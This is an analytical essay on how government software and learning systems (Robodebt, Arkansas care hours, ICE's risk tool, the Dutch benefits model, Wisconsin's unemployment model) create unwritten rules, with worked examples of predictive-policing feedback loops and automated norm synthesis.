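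Officials at the Department of Human Services devised the scheme in late 2014 and early 2015. The Department of Social Services had advised that using averages in this way was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March 2015, as one of 51 in the social services budget. The proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, so ministers approved the measure without being told of its central rule. Their approval could not have made the rule lawful anyway, because a Cabinet committee cannot amend an Act of Parliament.

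By the end of 2016 the public was complaining that the debts were wrong. An Ombudsman's investigation might have stopped the scheme, but in April 2017 the Ombudsman found that it complied with the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a second official had intentionally misled that investigation. Many people also won their appeals. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous first-tier tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. A tribunal could set aside an individual debt, but the scheme kept using the same calculation for everyone else.

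In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the legislation, and in November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averages alone. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce the debts based on averaging to zero. When the Federal Court approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's use of averaging gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act 1991.

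### An algorithm for home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for care at home for disabled people who might otherwise have to live in an institution. Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and needs help with eating, dressing and moving. Based on a nurse's assessment, his parents were paid to care for him 56 hours a week. When the state's Department of Human Services began allocating hours by algorithm, he got 32, although Brown and colleagues point out that his condition had not changed.

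The authorised rule in this case is looser than the others, since it leaves much to a nurse's judgment. The algorithm replaced that judgment with fixed conditions, some of them absurd. It reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". A nurse who met him would have known that the amputation was the reason, but the formula evidently treated the lack of foot problems as a sign that he needed less help.

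Calo and Citron report that the change hurt nearly half of Arkansas's Medicaid recipients. That figure must refer to recipients in the home-care programme, because most people on Medicaid get no home care. Some severely disabled people spent hours alone without access to food, medicine or a toilet.

Recipients exposed the errors by going to court. Officials admitted under questioning that they didn't know how the system worked and had failed to detect the mistakes the plaintiffs had found. Often they lacked the expertise to detect them. The algorithm's authors and the software vendors could not or would not explain the system either. A federal court barred the state from using it. A separate case in the state courts, brought by Ledgerwood and others, depended on how the department had adopted the system.

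### One option fewer

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) holds people whom the United States is trying to deport. The law lets ICE either detain or release many of them while their cases proceed. ICE officers use a program called the Risk Classification Assessment, which recommends what to do with each person. In 2017, the agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations.

No statute or regulation changed, and officers could in principle still release someone, but the software no longer supported that decision. Tech Policy Press says the change altered the outcome for thousands of people, and cites a study that estimated it cut releases by half. Journalists and lawyers made the change public. In 2020 a federal judge in *Velesaca v. Decker* ordered the agency's New York office, and no other, to stop detaining almost everyone it arrested and go back to deciding case by case.

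### When is a software change a rule?

American administrative law has a procedure for making rules, called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment, and then issues a final version that responds to the comments and gives reasons. The federal Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule includes any agency statement of general applicability and future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. States have similar laws.

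Some general statements are exempt from the procedure, including interpretations of existing rules, general statements of policy, and rules about an agency's own organisation or procedure. Agencies would like to fit as much as possible under these exemptions, so courts look past the label and ask whether the statement is binding in practice, meaning that officials treat the matter as settled. In a 1994 case that Citron cites, the Federal Communications Commission had called a policy statement non-binding but followed it in about 292 of 300 cases. The court held that the agency had adopted a rule.

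Software easily passes this test because a decision table applies its conditions every time, whereas the communications agency departed from its policy in around eight cases. Citron argues that a distorted rule applied in hundreds of thousands of cases is a new rule under the Act, and that agencies that encode it without notice and comment have broken the law. The Act exempts benefits from notice and comment, but Congress and federal agencies have overridden that exemption for programmes such as Medicaid and food stamps.

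An agency arguably can't adopt a rule by accident, because a programmer who mistypes a condition hasn't made a statement designed to prescribe anything. Citron replies that courts look at what an agency does, whatever its motive. But the communications agency had written its policy down and meant officials to use it. Colorado's officials never meant to refuse Medicaid to pregnant women, so the precedent applies only weakly to their case.

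It also matters whether a rule contradicts the law or fills a gap in it. Federal law forbade many of Colorado's rules, so the state could not have adopted them even after public hearings, and a court can strike down such a rule without considering how it was made. Publishing the rules would still have helped, because a doctor or a legal aid lawyer might have spotted the mistakes before anyone lost their insurance. But when an agency could lawfully have chosen either way, as Arkansas could when it decided how to allocate hours of care, the rule's legality depends on how the agency adopted it.

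Arkansas's supreme court ruled on an early stage of the *Ledgerwood* litigation in November 2017. On 14 May 2018, the trial court held that the department had introduced the algorithm without the public notice that Arkansas law requires, and barred its use until the department had adopted it properly. Calo and Citron (2020) cite this decision in an earlier draft of their article. The court did not rule out setting hours of care by formula. Its objection would not have applied if Arkansas had published the same formula, including the line about foot problems, considered the comments and then adopted it.

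People can also challenge a government tool in court for denying them a fair process, even if the agency adopted it correctly through notice and comment. Idaho used a budget tool to decide how much to spend on each disabled person's care, and more than 4,000 people joined a class action over the tool. The judge found that Idaho had built it from a small and unrepresentative set of data, had not recalibrated it each year as the state knew it should, and had no way to check whether the budgets met people's needs. Brown and colleagues explain that these failures were unconstitutional because the state cannot take away a benefit without a fair process.

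### The screens of eCAT

A tool can also bind officials without making decisions itself. Examiners at the Social Security Administration must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) when they first decide whether someone counts as disabled. It takes them through a five-step evaluation set by regulation, on a series of screens with required fields. It then produces a document that becomes the agency's official explanation of the decision, and judges rely on that document when they hear an appeal.

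In May 2026 Eli Talbert, a data scientist, argued in Tech Policy Press that a tool of this kind can amount to a rule. If the regulation allows a line of reasoning that the tool's screens have no place for, that reasoning won't appear in the explanation, and a judge can't tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the chance to use it. Talbert would require notice and comment for major changes to a tool if its use is mandatory in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, and if its design both limits legally permissible reasoning across cases and shapes the record that courts review.

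The agency could answer that eCAT only organises the work. Examiners still judge each claimant individually, the five steps come from a published regulation, and the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules of procedure. A paper form also has boxes, and nobody thinks an agency must consult the public before redesigning one. Talbert replies that eCAT does more than organise the work because the examiner cannot adjust the constraint to fit the case. He accepts that small changes to the interface should not count as rules.

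Talbert's main example does not fully support his argument. In version 9.0 of eCAT, the agency blocked examiners from "inadvertently" using a particular vocational rule to direct a decision. If the regulations already prohibited that use, the block prevented a mistake and brought examiners closer to the authorised rules. It created a new rule only if the regulations allowed that use. Talbert calls the ICE change the stronger case because it removed an outcome altogether.

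His third condition could also exempt an agency whose software records no reasons, because a software change would need public comment only when it shapes the official record of reasons. Citron found that the benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and law behind each small decision. People refused by such systems are worse off than eCAT's claimants. It would make more sense to apply the condition to any design that determines what a court can find out, including one that leaves no record.

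### How much of this did people decide?

Officials and programmers changed the rules in all five cases, and the software followed their instructions. The cases differ, though, in how much anyone actually decided.

In ICE's case, somebody chose to remove "release" from a list of possible recommendations, and the consequence was obvious. A memo banning release recommendations would have created much the same rule.

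Robodebt is nearly as clear. Senior officials chose averaging, and some of them knew of advice that it was unlawful. Services Australia, the agency that now pays these benefits, lists "PAYG Manual Intervention" among the scheme's early forms, so the scheme did not begin as fully automated. Automation made it easy to apply the same calculation to hundreds of thousands of people and leave each of them to find the error.

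Someone in Michigan had to decide what MiDAS would do when it received no answer, and may have thought of the choice as a routine technical default. The default amounted to a rule that silence proves intent, though it's unlikely that anyone at the agency deliberately adopted that rule.

Arkansas bought an algorithm without choosing the rules inside it. No official decided that an amputee needs less care because he has no foot problems, or knew that the system worked that way until the trial. The department was responsible for the purchase, but it would be misleading to say that people changed the rule, because nobody in Arkansas seems to have understood the new rule and preferred it to the old one.

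The objection is weakest in Colorado. State employees typed each of the 900 rules, but they usually thought they were copying the law. If someone had asked them whether pregnant women should lose Medicaid for not being in an approved facility, they would presumably have said no.

The objection is right that none of these systems made rules by themselves. But a rule can still govern many thousands of people without anyone in authority having chosen it, and hardly anyone knew about the rules in Colorado and Arkansas. The objection also helps assign blame. Better software testing would have caught much of what went wrong in Colorado, but it would not have stopped the Robodebt officials who hid things from ministers and investigators. Preventing another Robodebt requires dealing with that kind of concealment.

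### Officials invent rules too

Officials were making up rules long before they had computers. A clerk in a welfare office might always ask for a second proof of address, or turn away anyone who arrives after four o'clock. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats, and argued that their habits and shortcuts in effect become the policy the public experiences. On this view, software has only made an old practice more uniform and easier to inspect.

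*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, gives the standard account of how software takes over officials' decisions. It describes three stages, based on a study of the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the citizen and decides. In a screen-level bureaucracy, an official still handles the case but enters the details on a screen, and the software largely determines the result. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides ordinary cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff run the system, answer questions from the public and deal with objections.

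The discretion that front-line officials once had moves to the people who turn the legislation into decision trees and code, such as policy lawyers, systems analysts and programmers. Bovens and Zouridis saw a gain in this, because a citizen's grant no longer depends on which clerk opens the file. They also saw that the designers now made choices for everyone at once, with little of the supervision that front-line officials had been under, and they worried that a rigid system would mistreat people in unusual situations.

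The American and Australian cases mostly fit their account. In Arkansas, discretion moved from a nurse at the bedside to the people who wrote a formula. Examiners with eCAT and officers with the Risk Classification Assessment work at the screen level. Robodebt came close to the system level, because there was often no official between the citizen and the calculation.

The designers differed greatly from case to case, however. In Colorado they were state programmers, who had no authority to make policy but at least worked for the state. In Australia they included senior officials. In Arkansas they were outsiders whose product the department couldn't explain, so the agency had lost that discretion altogether. Calo and Citron think this undermines the case for having agencies at all, since legislatures give them power partly because they are supposed to have expertise.

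Colorado also shows that human review does not necessarily restore the old safeguard. Eligibility workers there reviewed the software's recommendations and issued the final decisions, but huge numbers of those decisions were still wrong. Citron attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it.

The workers did notice some of the errors, and they typed in fictitious data so that the software would produce the result they thought correct. Officials eventually published 5,943 pages of instructions for getting around the system. Many of these workarounds were presumably rules themselves (if the applicant is in this situation, enter that instead), and no legislature had adopted them either. Discretion therefore didn't move entirely to the designers, because front-line officials regained some of it, though they could use it only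 by putting false information into the state's records.

The objection is right that the old arrangement was flawed. Colorado made mistakes with food stamps before 2004, and an applicant who met a hostile clerk was unlikely to discover the clerk's private rule. But that rule affected only that clerk's applicants, who might do better at another office. A woman with breast cancer whom the software refused would have faced the same limit in every county in Colorado.

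Uniformity makes mistakes easier to correct, at least in principle. Retraining hundreds of clerks takes years, and some will go back to their old habits, whereas one edit to a decision table changes the result for every later applicant. Citron uses this to argue that courts should be more willing to pay for experts who can examine the code. Courts normally weigh the cost of providing an extra safeguard in every future case, but once an expert has found a wrong rule and a programmer has fixed it, the fix applies to later cases at almost no further cost. Someone still has to make the edit, however, and in Colorado that took nearly two years after the problem became public. The *Denver Post* reported a cancer survivor's trouble with the state's system in May 2005, and the state did not correct the rule until March 2007.

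## How does a system that learns from its own decisions create new categories?

Colorado's rule about pregnant women was an entry in a decision table, so a programmer who found it could delete it. Software that learns from past decisions may contain no such entry, because training only adjusts its parameters until it sorts old cases roughly as officials did. The boundary it draws between those cases acts as a rule, even if no official wrote or intended it.

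Suppose the clerk in the invented parking city has dealt with six motorcycles. She applied the two-hour limit for cars, so she let off those that stayed 30, 70 and 95 minutes and fined those that stayed 125, 140 and 200. A simple training procedure might put the cut-off halfway between the longest stay she allowed and the shortest stay she fined, which is 110 minutes. The software will then fine a motorcycle that stays 115 minutes, although the clerk would have let it off. If her files had happened to include one more motorcycle, let off after 118 minutes, the cut-off would have been 121.5 minutes.

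The files may also not show what the clerk cared about. If the three motorcycles she fined were the only three near the station, then "stayed too long" and "parked near the station" fit her decisions equally well. The procedure may learn either condition or a mixture of both, and all of these would score the same when checked for accuracy against the same files.

### How a score becomes a rule

Many systems of this kind score each case. From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score applications for childcare and rent benefits. Each month the model gave new and changed applications a score from 0 to 1, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand before paying.

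In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), a junior finance minister, explained where the scores came from. Staff chose possible indicators, such as income, number of children and the distance between home and nursery. Training on thousands of applications that staff had already judged correct or incorrect then set the weight of each indicator and the value at which it began to matter. For example, if applications with a distant nursery contained more errors, the model might use a cut-off of ten kilometres, a figure drawn from the applications rather than from the law on childcare benefit.

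A score has no effect on anyone until the agency attaches a decision to it. If s(x) is the score of application x and τ is a fixed threshold, the operating rule is:

if s(x) ≥ τ, hold the payment and check the application.

Suppose a simplified model adds 0.3 to a family's score for a distant nursery, 0.3 for a small parental contribution to the fees and 0.2 for a single parent, and the threshold is 0.5. No single feature reaches the threshold, but any two do. The agency therefore checks every family with at least two of the three features, a rule that nobody wrote down. If the threshold rises to 0.6, the rule changes, and the agency checks only families with both a distant nursery and a small contribution, whether or not the parent is single.

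The Dutch authority checked as many applications as it had staff for, so the cut-off score moved from month to month, and whether a family had to wait could depend on who else had applied. The average score was 0.05 and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2, so the authority checked a small group with the highest scores.

The letter lists several characteristics that were over-represented among the families with the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit: living in a city, a family income below €20,000, no partner, several children in care for many hours, a distant nursery, and no Dutch nationality. None of these is an offence, and no official had defined a category of applicants by combining them. Low-income families receive the largest benefits. The state secretary thought this partly explained the pattern, but she couldn't rule out bias.

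The law on childcare benefit sets the conditions for receiving it. Under the test for an unenacted rule, choosing which applications to check first mostly fills a gap in that law, but the use of nationality contradicted it. Applicants got a higher score for not having Dutch nationality. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published by the Dutch data protection authority in July 2020, concluded that this was unlawful, because a less intrusive method was available, and that it was discriminatory. The tax authority had told the regulator in 2017 that it didn't use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In 2019 the director of its benefits department conceded that this answer had not been entirely complete.

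Amnesty International made a similar charge in October 2021 in *Xenophobic Machines*, a report on the wider scandal in which the authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters. The report attributed discrimination in the scandal to the unregulated use of algorithms. But staff, not the model, had chosen nationality as an indicator, partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because they had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. Training determined how much weight the model gave to nationality.

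### Learning only from the cases it checks

An agency usually finds out whether a claim was correct only when an official checks it. An agency that retrains its model on the results of its checks is therefore using data that the model helped to select.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes mathematically what can happen when a system learns from its own decisions. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers, and the crimes those officers discover are added to the records. The paper's simplest model has one officer and two districts, A and B. The aim is for each district's share of visits to match its share of crime.

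The model represents the records as an urn of balls labelled A or B, for two districts. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the district on its label and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball with the same label. The proportion of A balls is therefore both the software's estimate of A's share of crime and the probability that the officer goes there next.

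Suppose both districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each kind. The first discovery is equally likely to be in A or B. If it is in A, the urn then holds two A balls and one B ball, and the chance that the next discovery is also in A rises to 2/3. After a second discovery in A, it rises to 3/4. The chance that the first three discoveries are all in A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice what it would be if the officer chose the district each day by tossing a coin.

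These early results never wash out. If the urn starts with a balls for A and b for B, then A's long-run share of visits, x, is a random draw from a beta distribution, with probability density proportional to

x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1).

The crime rate doesn't appear in this formula because it affects only how fast the urn fills. The table applies the formula to three starting records. The right answer is 50% in all three cases because the districts have the same crime rate.

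| Starting balls (A, B) | Average long-run share for A | Range covering 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| 6, 4 | 60% | 30% to 86% |
| 60, 40 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

When the record is short, the result depends mostly on luck. A longer record reduces the luck but preserves any initial imbalance. If police used to spend 60% of their time in A, they will have made about 60% of their discoveries there, and the software will keep sending them there about 60% of the time. New data will seem to confirm this allocation.

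When the crime rates differ, the long-run result no longer depends on the starting balls. Suppose a visit to A leads to a discovery 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, so B has 11/21, or 52.4%, of the crime. If the officer visits the districts equally often, there will be 11 discoveries in B for every 10 in A, which is correct. But once the visits are also in the ratio of 11 to 10, there will be 121 discoveries in B for every 100 in A. The ratio of discoveries in B to those in A is always 10% higher than the ratio of visits, so the urn can't settle at the correct share. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, it ends up sending the officer to B every time.

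That is a result about the limit, and the limit can be a very long way off. If we ignore chance and follow the averages from a start of ten balls each, the urn develops like this:

| Balls for A | Balls for B | Share of visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 126 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 1,585 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 19,953 | 67% |

The urn's share passes the correct value of 52.4% when the urn holds about 55 balls, and it keeps rising. A single officer who made about one discovery every ten days would need more than sixty years to reach the third row. A difference of one percentage point would therefore distort a real police force's patrols long before it left one district without police, and the software would probably be replaced before that happened.

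Larger differences have faster effects. Ensign and colleagues also simulated districts of Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use. The two districts with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls and had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Based on those rates, the first should have received 56.7% of the police, but in simulations lasting 1,000 days it ended up with all of them. Each ball also had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate software that uses only recent data. This probably sped up the shift, because old records no longer kept the shares stable.

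Crimes that residents report can weaken the loop, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. Give discoveries a weight of w and reports a weight of 1 − w, and let p and q be the true crime rates in A and B. A's share of visits, x, then settles where it equals A's share of new entries:

x = [wxp + (1 − w)p] ÷ [wxp + w(1 − x)q + (1 − w)(p + q)].

With equal weights and the two Oakland rates, x comes to about 60%, which is still wrong, but only by about three percentage points. The formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both districts, but Ensign and colleagues point to considerable evidence that they don't. Benefit agencies get tip-offs, but neighbours can't see most mistakes on a claim form, so benefit checks are probably closer to the version of the model with discoveries only.

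### Correcting the loop

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting this by discarding some of the discoveries. After each discovery, they draw a second ball and add a new ball for the discovery only if the second ball's label differs from the first's. If A gets 90% of the visits, this discards 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B.

Over 1,000 days with a crime rate of 10% in both districts, the officer makes 900 visits to A and finds 90 crimes, of which the urn keeps 9. The officer finds 10 crimes in 100 visits to B, and the urn keeps 9 of those too. If A's crime rate is 11% instead, the urn keeps an average of 9.9 crimes from A and 9 from B, which matches the ratio of their crime rates.

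This discards more than four-fifths of the data. Another method, long used in surveys, keeps every discovery but gives it less weight the more often officers visit the district. Both methods require officers to visit every district at least occasionally, because a district nobody visits produces no data.

Ensign and colleagues also filtered the data going into a version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program. In 300 simulated years without the filter, its predictions varied wildly from one run to the next. With the filter, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares.

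The urn model produces runaway feedback because it counts discoveries without adjusting for the number of visits. In the example with equal crime rates, A has 90 discoveries and B has 10, but both have one for every ten visits. Software trained on correct claims as well as incorrect ones can compare discoveries per check. But where checks are rare, a few clean results might lead it to stop checking a group whose claims contain many errors, and there would then be no new results to reveal the mistake.

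### Did the Dutch model learn from itself?

The Staatssecretaris van Financiën wrote in a letter that staff first trained the model on applications they had already reviewed, and later added applications that the model itself had selected. The weights of the indicators changed with each update, and indicators that no longer helped to predict errors dropped out. The model was therefore "self-learning" in the sense that it learned from cases it had selected. But people supplied the examples and sometimes added or removed an indicator, and the letter doesn't describe a model that rewrote itself between updates.

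The feedback loop doesn't seem to have grown out of control, at least for nationality. According to the letter, the nationality indicator's influence on the score fell over the years because the model received more and more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. Staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. The training data included correct applications and some chosen at random, the two kinds of data most likely to keep such a loop under control. Another indicator, the age of an applicant's citizen service number, could have carried some of the same information, since people who move to the Netherlands as adults get their numbers later in life.

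The labels were a weaker point. Reviewers who suspected a mistake asked the family for documents. The authority wrongly cut the benefit if the family didn't send them or if it failed to record them properly itself. Such a case could well have entered the training data as an incorrect application, and the next version of the model would then have given similar families a higher score. Random selection doesn't prevent this, because a family picked at random can also lose its paperwork.

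The authority did evaluate the model along the way, checking how it worked technically, how staff handled the cases and how much money it brought in. The state secretary admitted that the authority had not thought enough about the model's purpose or overall results. People doing this kind of evaluation can conclude that a model predicts errors well without noticing which families it keeps selecting.

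### One entry in an image bank

A system can turn a past decision into a rule without any statistics. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break its rules. Software converts each image into a string of data, called a hash, and looks for matches on Meta's platforms. For some banks, it can remove matching posts automatically. Adding an image to one of these banks creates the rule "remove anything that matches this".

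In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. Sixteen months later Meta removed it because a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different policy. Meta restored the post only after the case reached the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions.

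Other users had posted the same cartoon, and the software removed those copies too. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals (98%). The total number of removals is not public because Meta barred the Board from disclosing it.

Each successful appeal restored one post but left the bank unchanged, so the system removed the next copy too. This is almost the reverse of the problem in the policing model, because Meta had excellent evidence about the outcomes of its decisions but didn't use it to correct the rule. The removals and successful appeals had triggered an automatic alert to an engineering team, but a month later nobody had taken the image out of the bank.

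Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image goes into this type of bank. This reduces wrong entries but does nothing about the ones that get through. The Board recommended that Meta reassess images when users often win appeals against their removal, and set a time limit for removing wrong entries from the bank. Meta responded in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was developing ways to flag such images and testing a "hygiene sweep" based on appeals.

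The cartoon rule was easy to repair once someone looked at it, because deleting one entry would have stopped all further removals. A trained model that had learned to treat drawings of police violence as support for criminals would have been harder to repair, because it would have had no such entry to delete.

### The system that "taught itself" the rules

During the pandemic, Wisconsin's unemployment agency fell far behind on claims. When it couldn't confirm that someone was eligible, it placed a hold on the claim until a staff member reviewed it. In November 2020, 98,915 holds were waiting for review. The agency worked with Google on a model that predicted which holds staff would remove and gave each prediction a confidence score.

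*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a senior official's claim that the AI "taught itself all of the eligibility rules in the state of Wisconsin" from four million decided claims and "made no mistakes", but notes that it is unclear what "no mistakes" means. Route Fifty's *State leaders count up modernization wins* (2023) also gives the figure of four million claims and reports the agency's statement that the model cleared the backlog "virtually overnight".

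In a December 2021 audit, however, the Wisconsin Legislature's Legislative Audit Bureau reported that the agency described the training data as 2,945,120 decisions about holds, involving 717,404 people. The model learned to predict what staff had done with holds, which is not the same as learning the eligibility rules. If staff had tended to remove one kind of hold too readily, the model would have scored better in training by copying them.

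The agency also chose not to use the model for claims under Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a new federal programme, because there were too few past cases. Someone who knew the rules could have applied them to the programme's first claimant.

The model also made mistakes, by the agency's own estimates. Between December 2020 and June 2021, the agency removed 169,257 holds with the model's help, and the projected weekly error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%. In one week in December, it removed 45,913 holds with a projected error rate of about 23%, so it expected more than 10,000 of those removals to be wrong.

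The comparison with human staff is less clear. Ho and colleagues note that a federal quality measure finds faults in 29% to 33% of decisions, but that figure includes procedural faults such as a poor explanation. The agency said nobody was denied benefits because of the model, since any hold the model didn't remove stayed in the queue for a person. The mistakes therefore mostly cost the state money. Wisconsin law doesn't let the agency recover an overpayment that was its own fault.

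Unlike the Dutch authority, the agency didn't retrain its model. It told the auditors that newer data would include holds removed because of the model's predictions, so a retrained model "would be based on the model's results". This is the feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues describe, and freezing the model was a reasonable way to avoid it.

But the agency gave much the same reason for not recalculating its error rates, where it makes less sense. The auditors replied that they had asked the agency to monitor the model's accuracy, not to retrain it. Staff could have investigated a random sample of the removed holds without seeing the predictions, to get new results that didn't depend on the model. The agency had some reason to check, because its regular payment reviews had found more errors made by the agency itself since the model came into use.

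### Does a person still decide?

Agencies can reply that a score is only advice and that an official makes the decision. If so, the boundary in the model is only a suggestion, and how the official acts on it determines the rule in practice.

The Dutch authority had one of the better arrangements for this. Its reviewers checked each application against the legal requirements without knowing its score or why the model had selected it, so they couldn't defer to the score. But selection had already delayed the payment, so the model largely determined which families had to wait, even though a person decided whether they were entitled to the money. New applicants sometimes waited several months, which the state secretary acknowledged could get them into financial difficulty.

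In Wisconsin, staff worked out how many holds to remove that week and the projected error rate, and managers approved the total as a batch. The agency had set no maximum error rate for approval. The audit found no evidence that anyone reviewed each person's claim, so the managers in effect approved a threshold, which the model applied to individuals.

The evidence on how far people who review individual cases defer to the software is thin and mixed. Meta's reviewers overturned the software's removals in 210 of 215 appeals, so they were willing to disagree with it, but they saw those cases only because users had complained. In Connecticut, food-aid workers distrusted a program that prepared benefit renewals for them, and some repeated its work. Ho and colleagues report that some workers took its requests for individual review as notes from a colleague who was shirking. The average time to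 reach a decision went up.

Nevada's plan to use a Google system in unemployment appeals illustrates the opposite risk. The system reads the transcripts and evidence and recommends a decision, reportedly cutting the work from several hours to five minutes. Officials stress that a person reviews every decision. But five minutes is hardly enough to read the evidence in a case that used to take hours, so the reviewer will have to rely on the software's account of it. A former deputy director at the federal labour department told a journalist that such a system was "a little bit concerning" when officials are under pressure to clear a backlog.

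Neither the Wisconsin audit nor Ho and colleagues' account of Nevada includes a figure for how often reviewers depart from a recommendation. Such a figure would be useful but hard to interpret, because a reviewer who agrees with the software 98% of the time may be deferring to it or may be working with good software. To find out which, an agency could hide the recommendation from a random half of its reviewers and compare their decisions with those of the other half. It could also include some recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers accept.

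Dutch regulators are still trying to establish how well such instruments work. On 1 December 2025, the deadline the regulators had urgently requested, the tax authority sent them a plan for testing its selection instruments. Their assessment, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), followed in February, more than five years after the report on nationality.

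## How does an enforcement system write and revise its own rules?

The Dutch benefits model changed only when staff retrained it. Some newer systems draft and edit rules while in use, without waiting for staff. Two such guardrails, LiSA and VEPA, came out in May and October 2026. Both store what they learn as separate rules, in English or in a simple formal language, so a person can at least read them. Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which many programs share an environment, had already worked for decades on how to find good rules automatically and change those that aren't working.

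### Finding a rule in recorded behaviour

In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) study rules, which they call norms, with three parts: a condition that switches the norm on, a state that the norm then prohibits or requires, and a deadline that switches it off. An example is "After entering the school zone, do not speed until you leave it."

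A program that synthesises a norm starts from records of behaviour that someone has labelled good or bad, according to whether the system met its objective. It looks for a norm that all the bad records violate and none of the good ones do. The objective usually can't serve as the norm. For example, drivers don't directly control whether they collide, so a ban on collisions is no use to them. But if the records show collisions whenever cars go very fast, a speed limit might work.

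Suppose the records contain three trips past a school, one of which ended in a collision. Two different norms fit all three.

| Trip | Label | Norm A: no speeding from entry until exit | Norm B: no speeding from entry until the car slows down or exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| enter, fast | bad | violated | violated |
| enter, exit, fast | good | obeyed | obeyed |
| enter, slow, exit | good | obeyed | obeyed |
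| enter, slow, fast | not in the records | violated | obeyed |

Norm B lets a driver speed past the school after slowing down once. Nothing in the records favours A over B, so which norm the program chooses depends on how it happens to search. The clerk's six motorcycles left the same kind of choice open.

Sometimes no norm fits. If a camera checks a parked car once an hour and records only "parked" or "gone", it records a one-hour stay as "parked, gone" and a three-hour stay as "parked, parked, parked, gone". Norms of this type can't count repetitions, so any norm that penalises the long stay also penalises the short one. The city would have to add "over two hours" to what the camera records before a program could learn the two-hour limit. Someone has to choose what the records can describe before the software can learn anything, and that choice limits which rules it can find.

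### Why the search is hard

Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that norm synthesis is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed norm against the records, but nobody knows a method that finds a fitting norm quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Trying every candidate is impractical. The condition, the prohibited state and the deadline can each be any set of the states in the records, so 20 different states give 2^60 possible prohibitions, more than a billion billion.

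The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a set of trips. In the puzzle, each variable is true or false, and each clause lists three variables with a required value for each. A clause is satisfied if at least one of its variables has the required value. The proof gives each variable two states, one for "true" and one for "false", and adds labelled trips that force exactly one of the two to be a deadline. Each clause becomes a good trip through three of these states, which obeys the norm only if at least one of them is a deadline. Finding a norm that fits all the trips therefore solves the puzzle, and nobody knows a fast method for solving all such puzzles.

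Dell'Anna and colleagues show that finding the smallest change that makes an existing norm fit the records is NP-complete, like the original search. Keeping the change small makes sense because people may have accepted the existing norm. But if the permitted change is large enough, revision becomes the same problem as the original search.

Norms that depend on past events are even harder to find than fixed norms. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, describe a producer who makes one item at a time and two customers who keep requesting it. A fixed rule based only on the current requests must either turn the same customer away every time or leave the choice open, in which case one customer might wait forever. A rule that tracks whose turn it is can serve both. Finding a fixed norm is NP-complete, even with a full model of the system. Huang and colleagues prove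 that finding a norm with this kind of memory is EXPTIME-complete, so no method can be fast in every case.

These results concern the worst case, and a program may still solve small or tidy problems exactly. But the designers of a guardrail can't count on finding the best rule, or even one that fits. LiSA and VEPA both use a language model to generate candidate rules and ordinary programs to filter them, which takes advantage of the fact that checking a rule is easier than finding one.

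### Loosening and tightening a rule

Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, classify revisions by how they change the set of behaviours that violate a norm. A relaxation makes this set smaller, and a strengthening makes it larger. Any other change is an alteration, such as switching priority on a narrow road to cars from the other end.

In one example, a road is 10 km long and has a speed limit of 15 km/h, but the system's objective is for no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. A car travelling at the limit takes 40 minutes, so drivers who obey the limit take too long to meet the objective. The software could raise the limit to 20 km/h, which would cut the trip to 30 minutes. It could apply the limit only in heavy traffic, or only on the first half of the road. It could also keep the limit and cut the fine from €10,000 to €5, so that more drivers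 break the limit.

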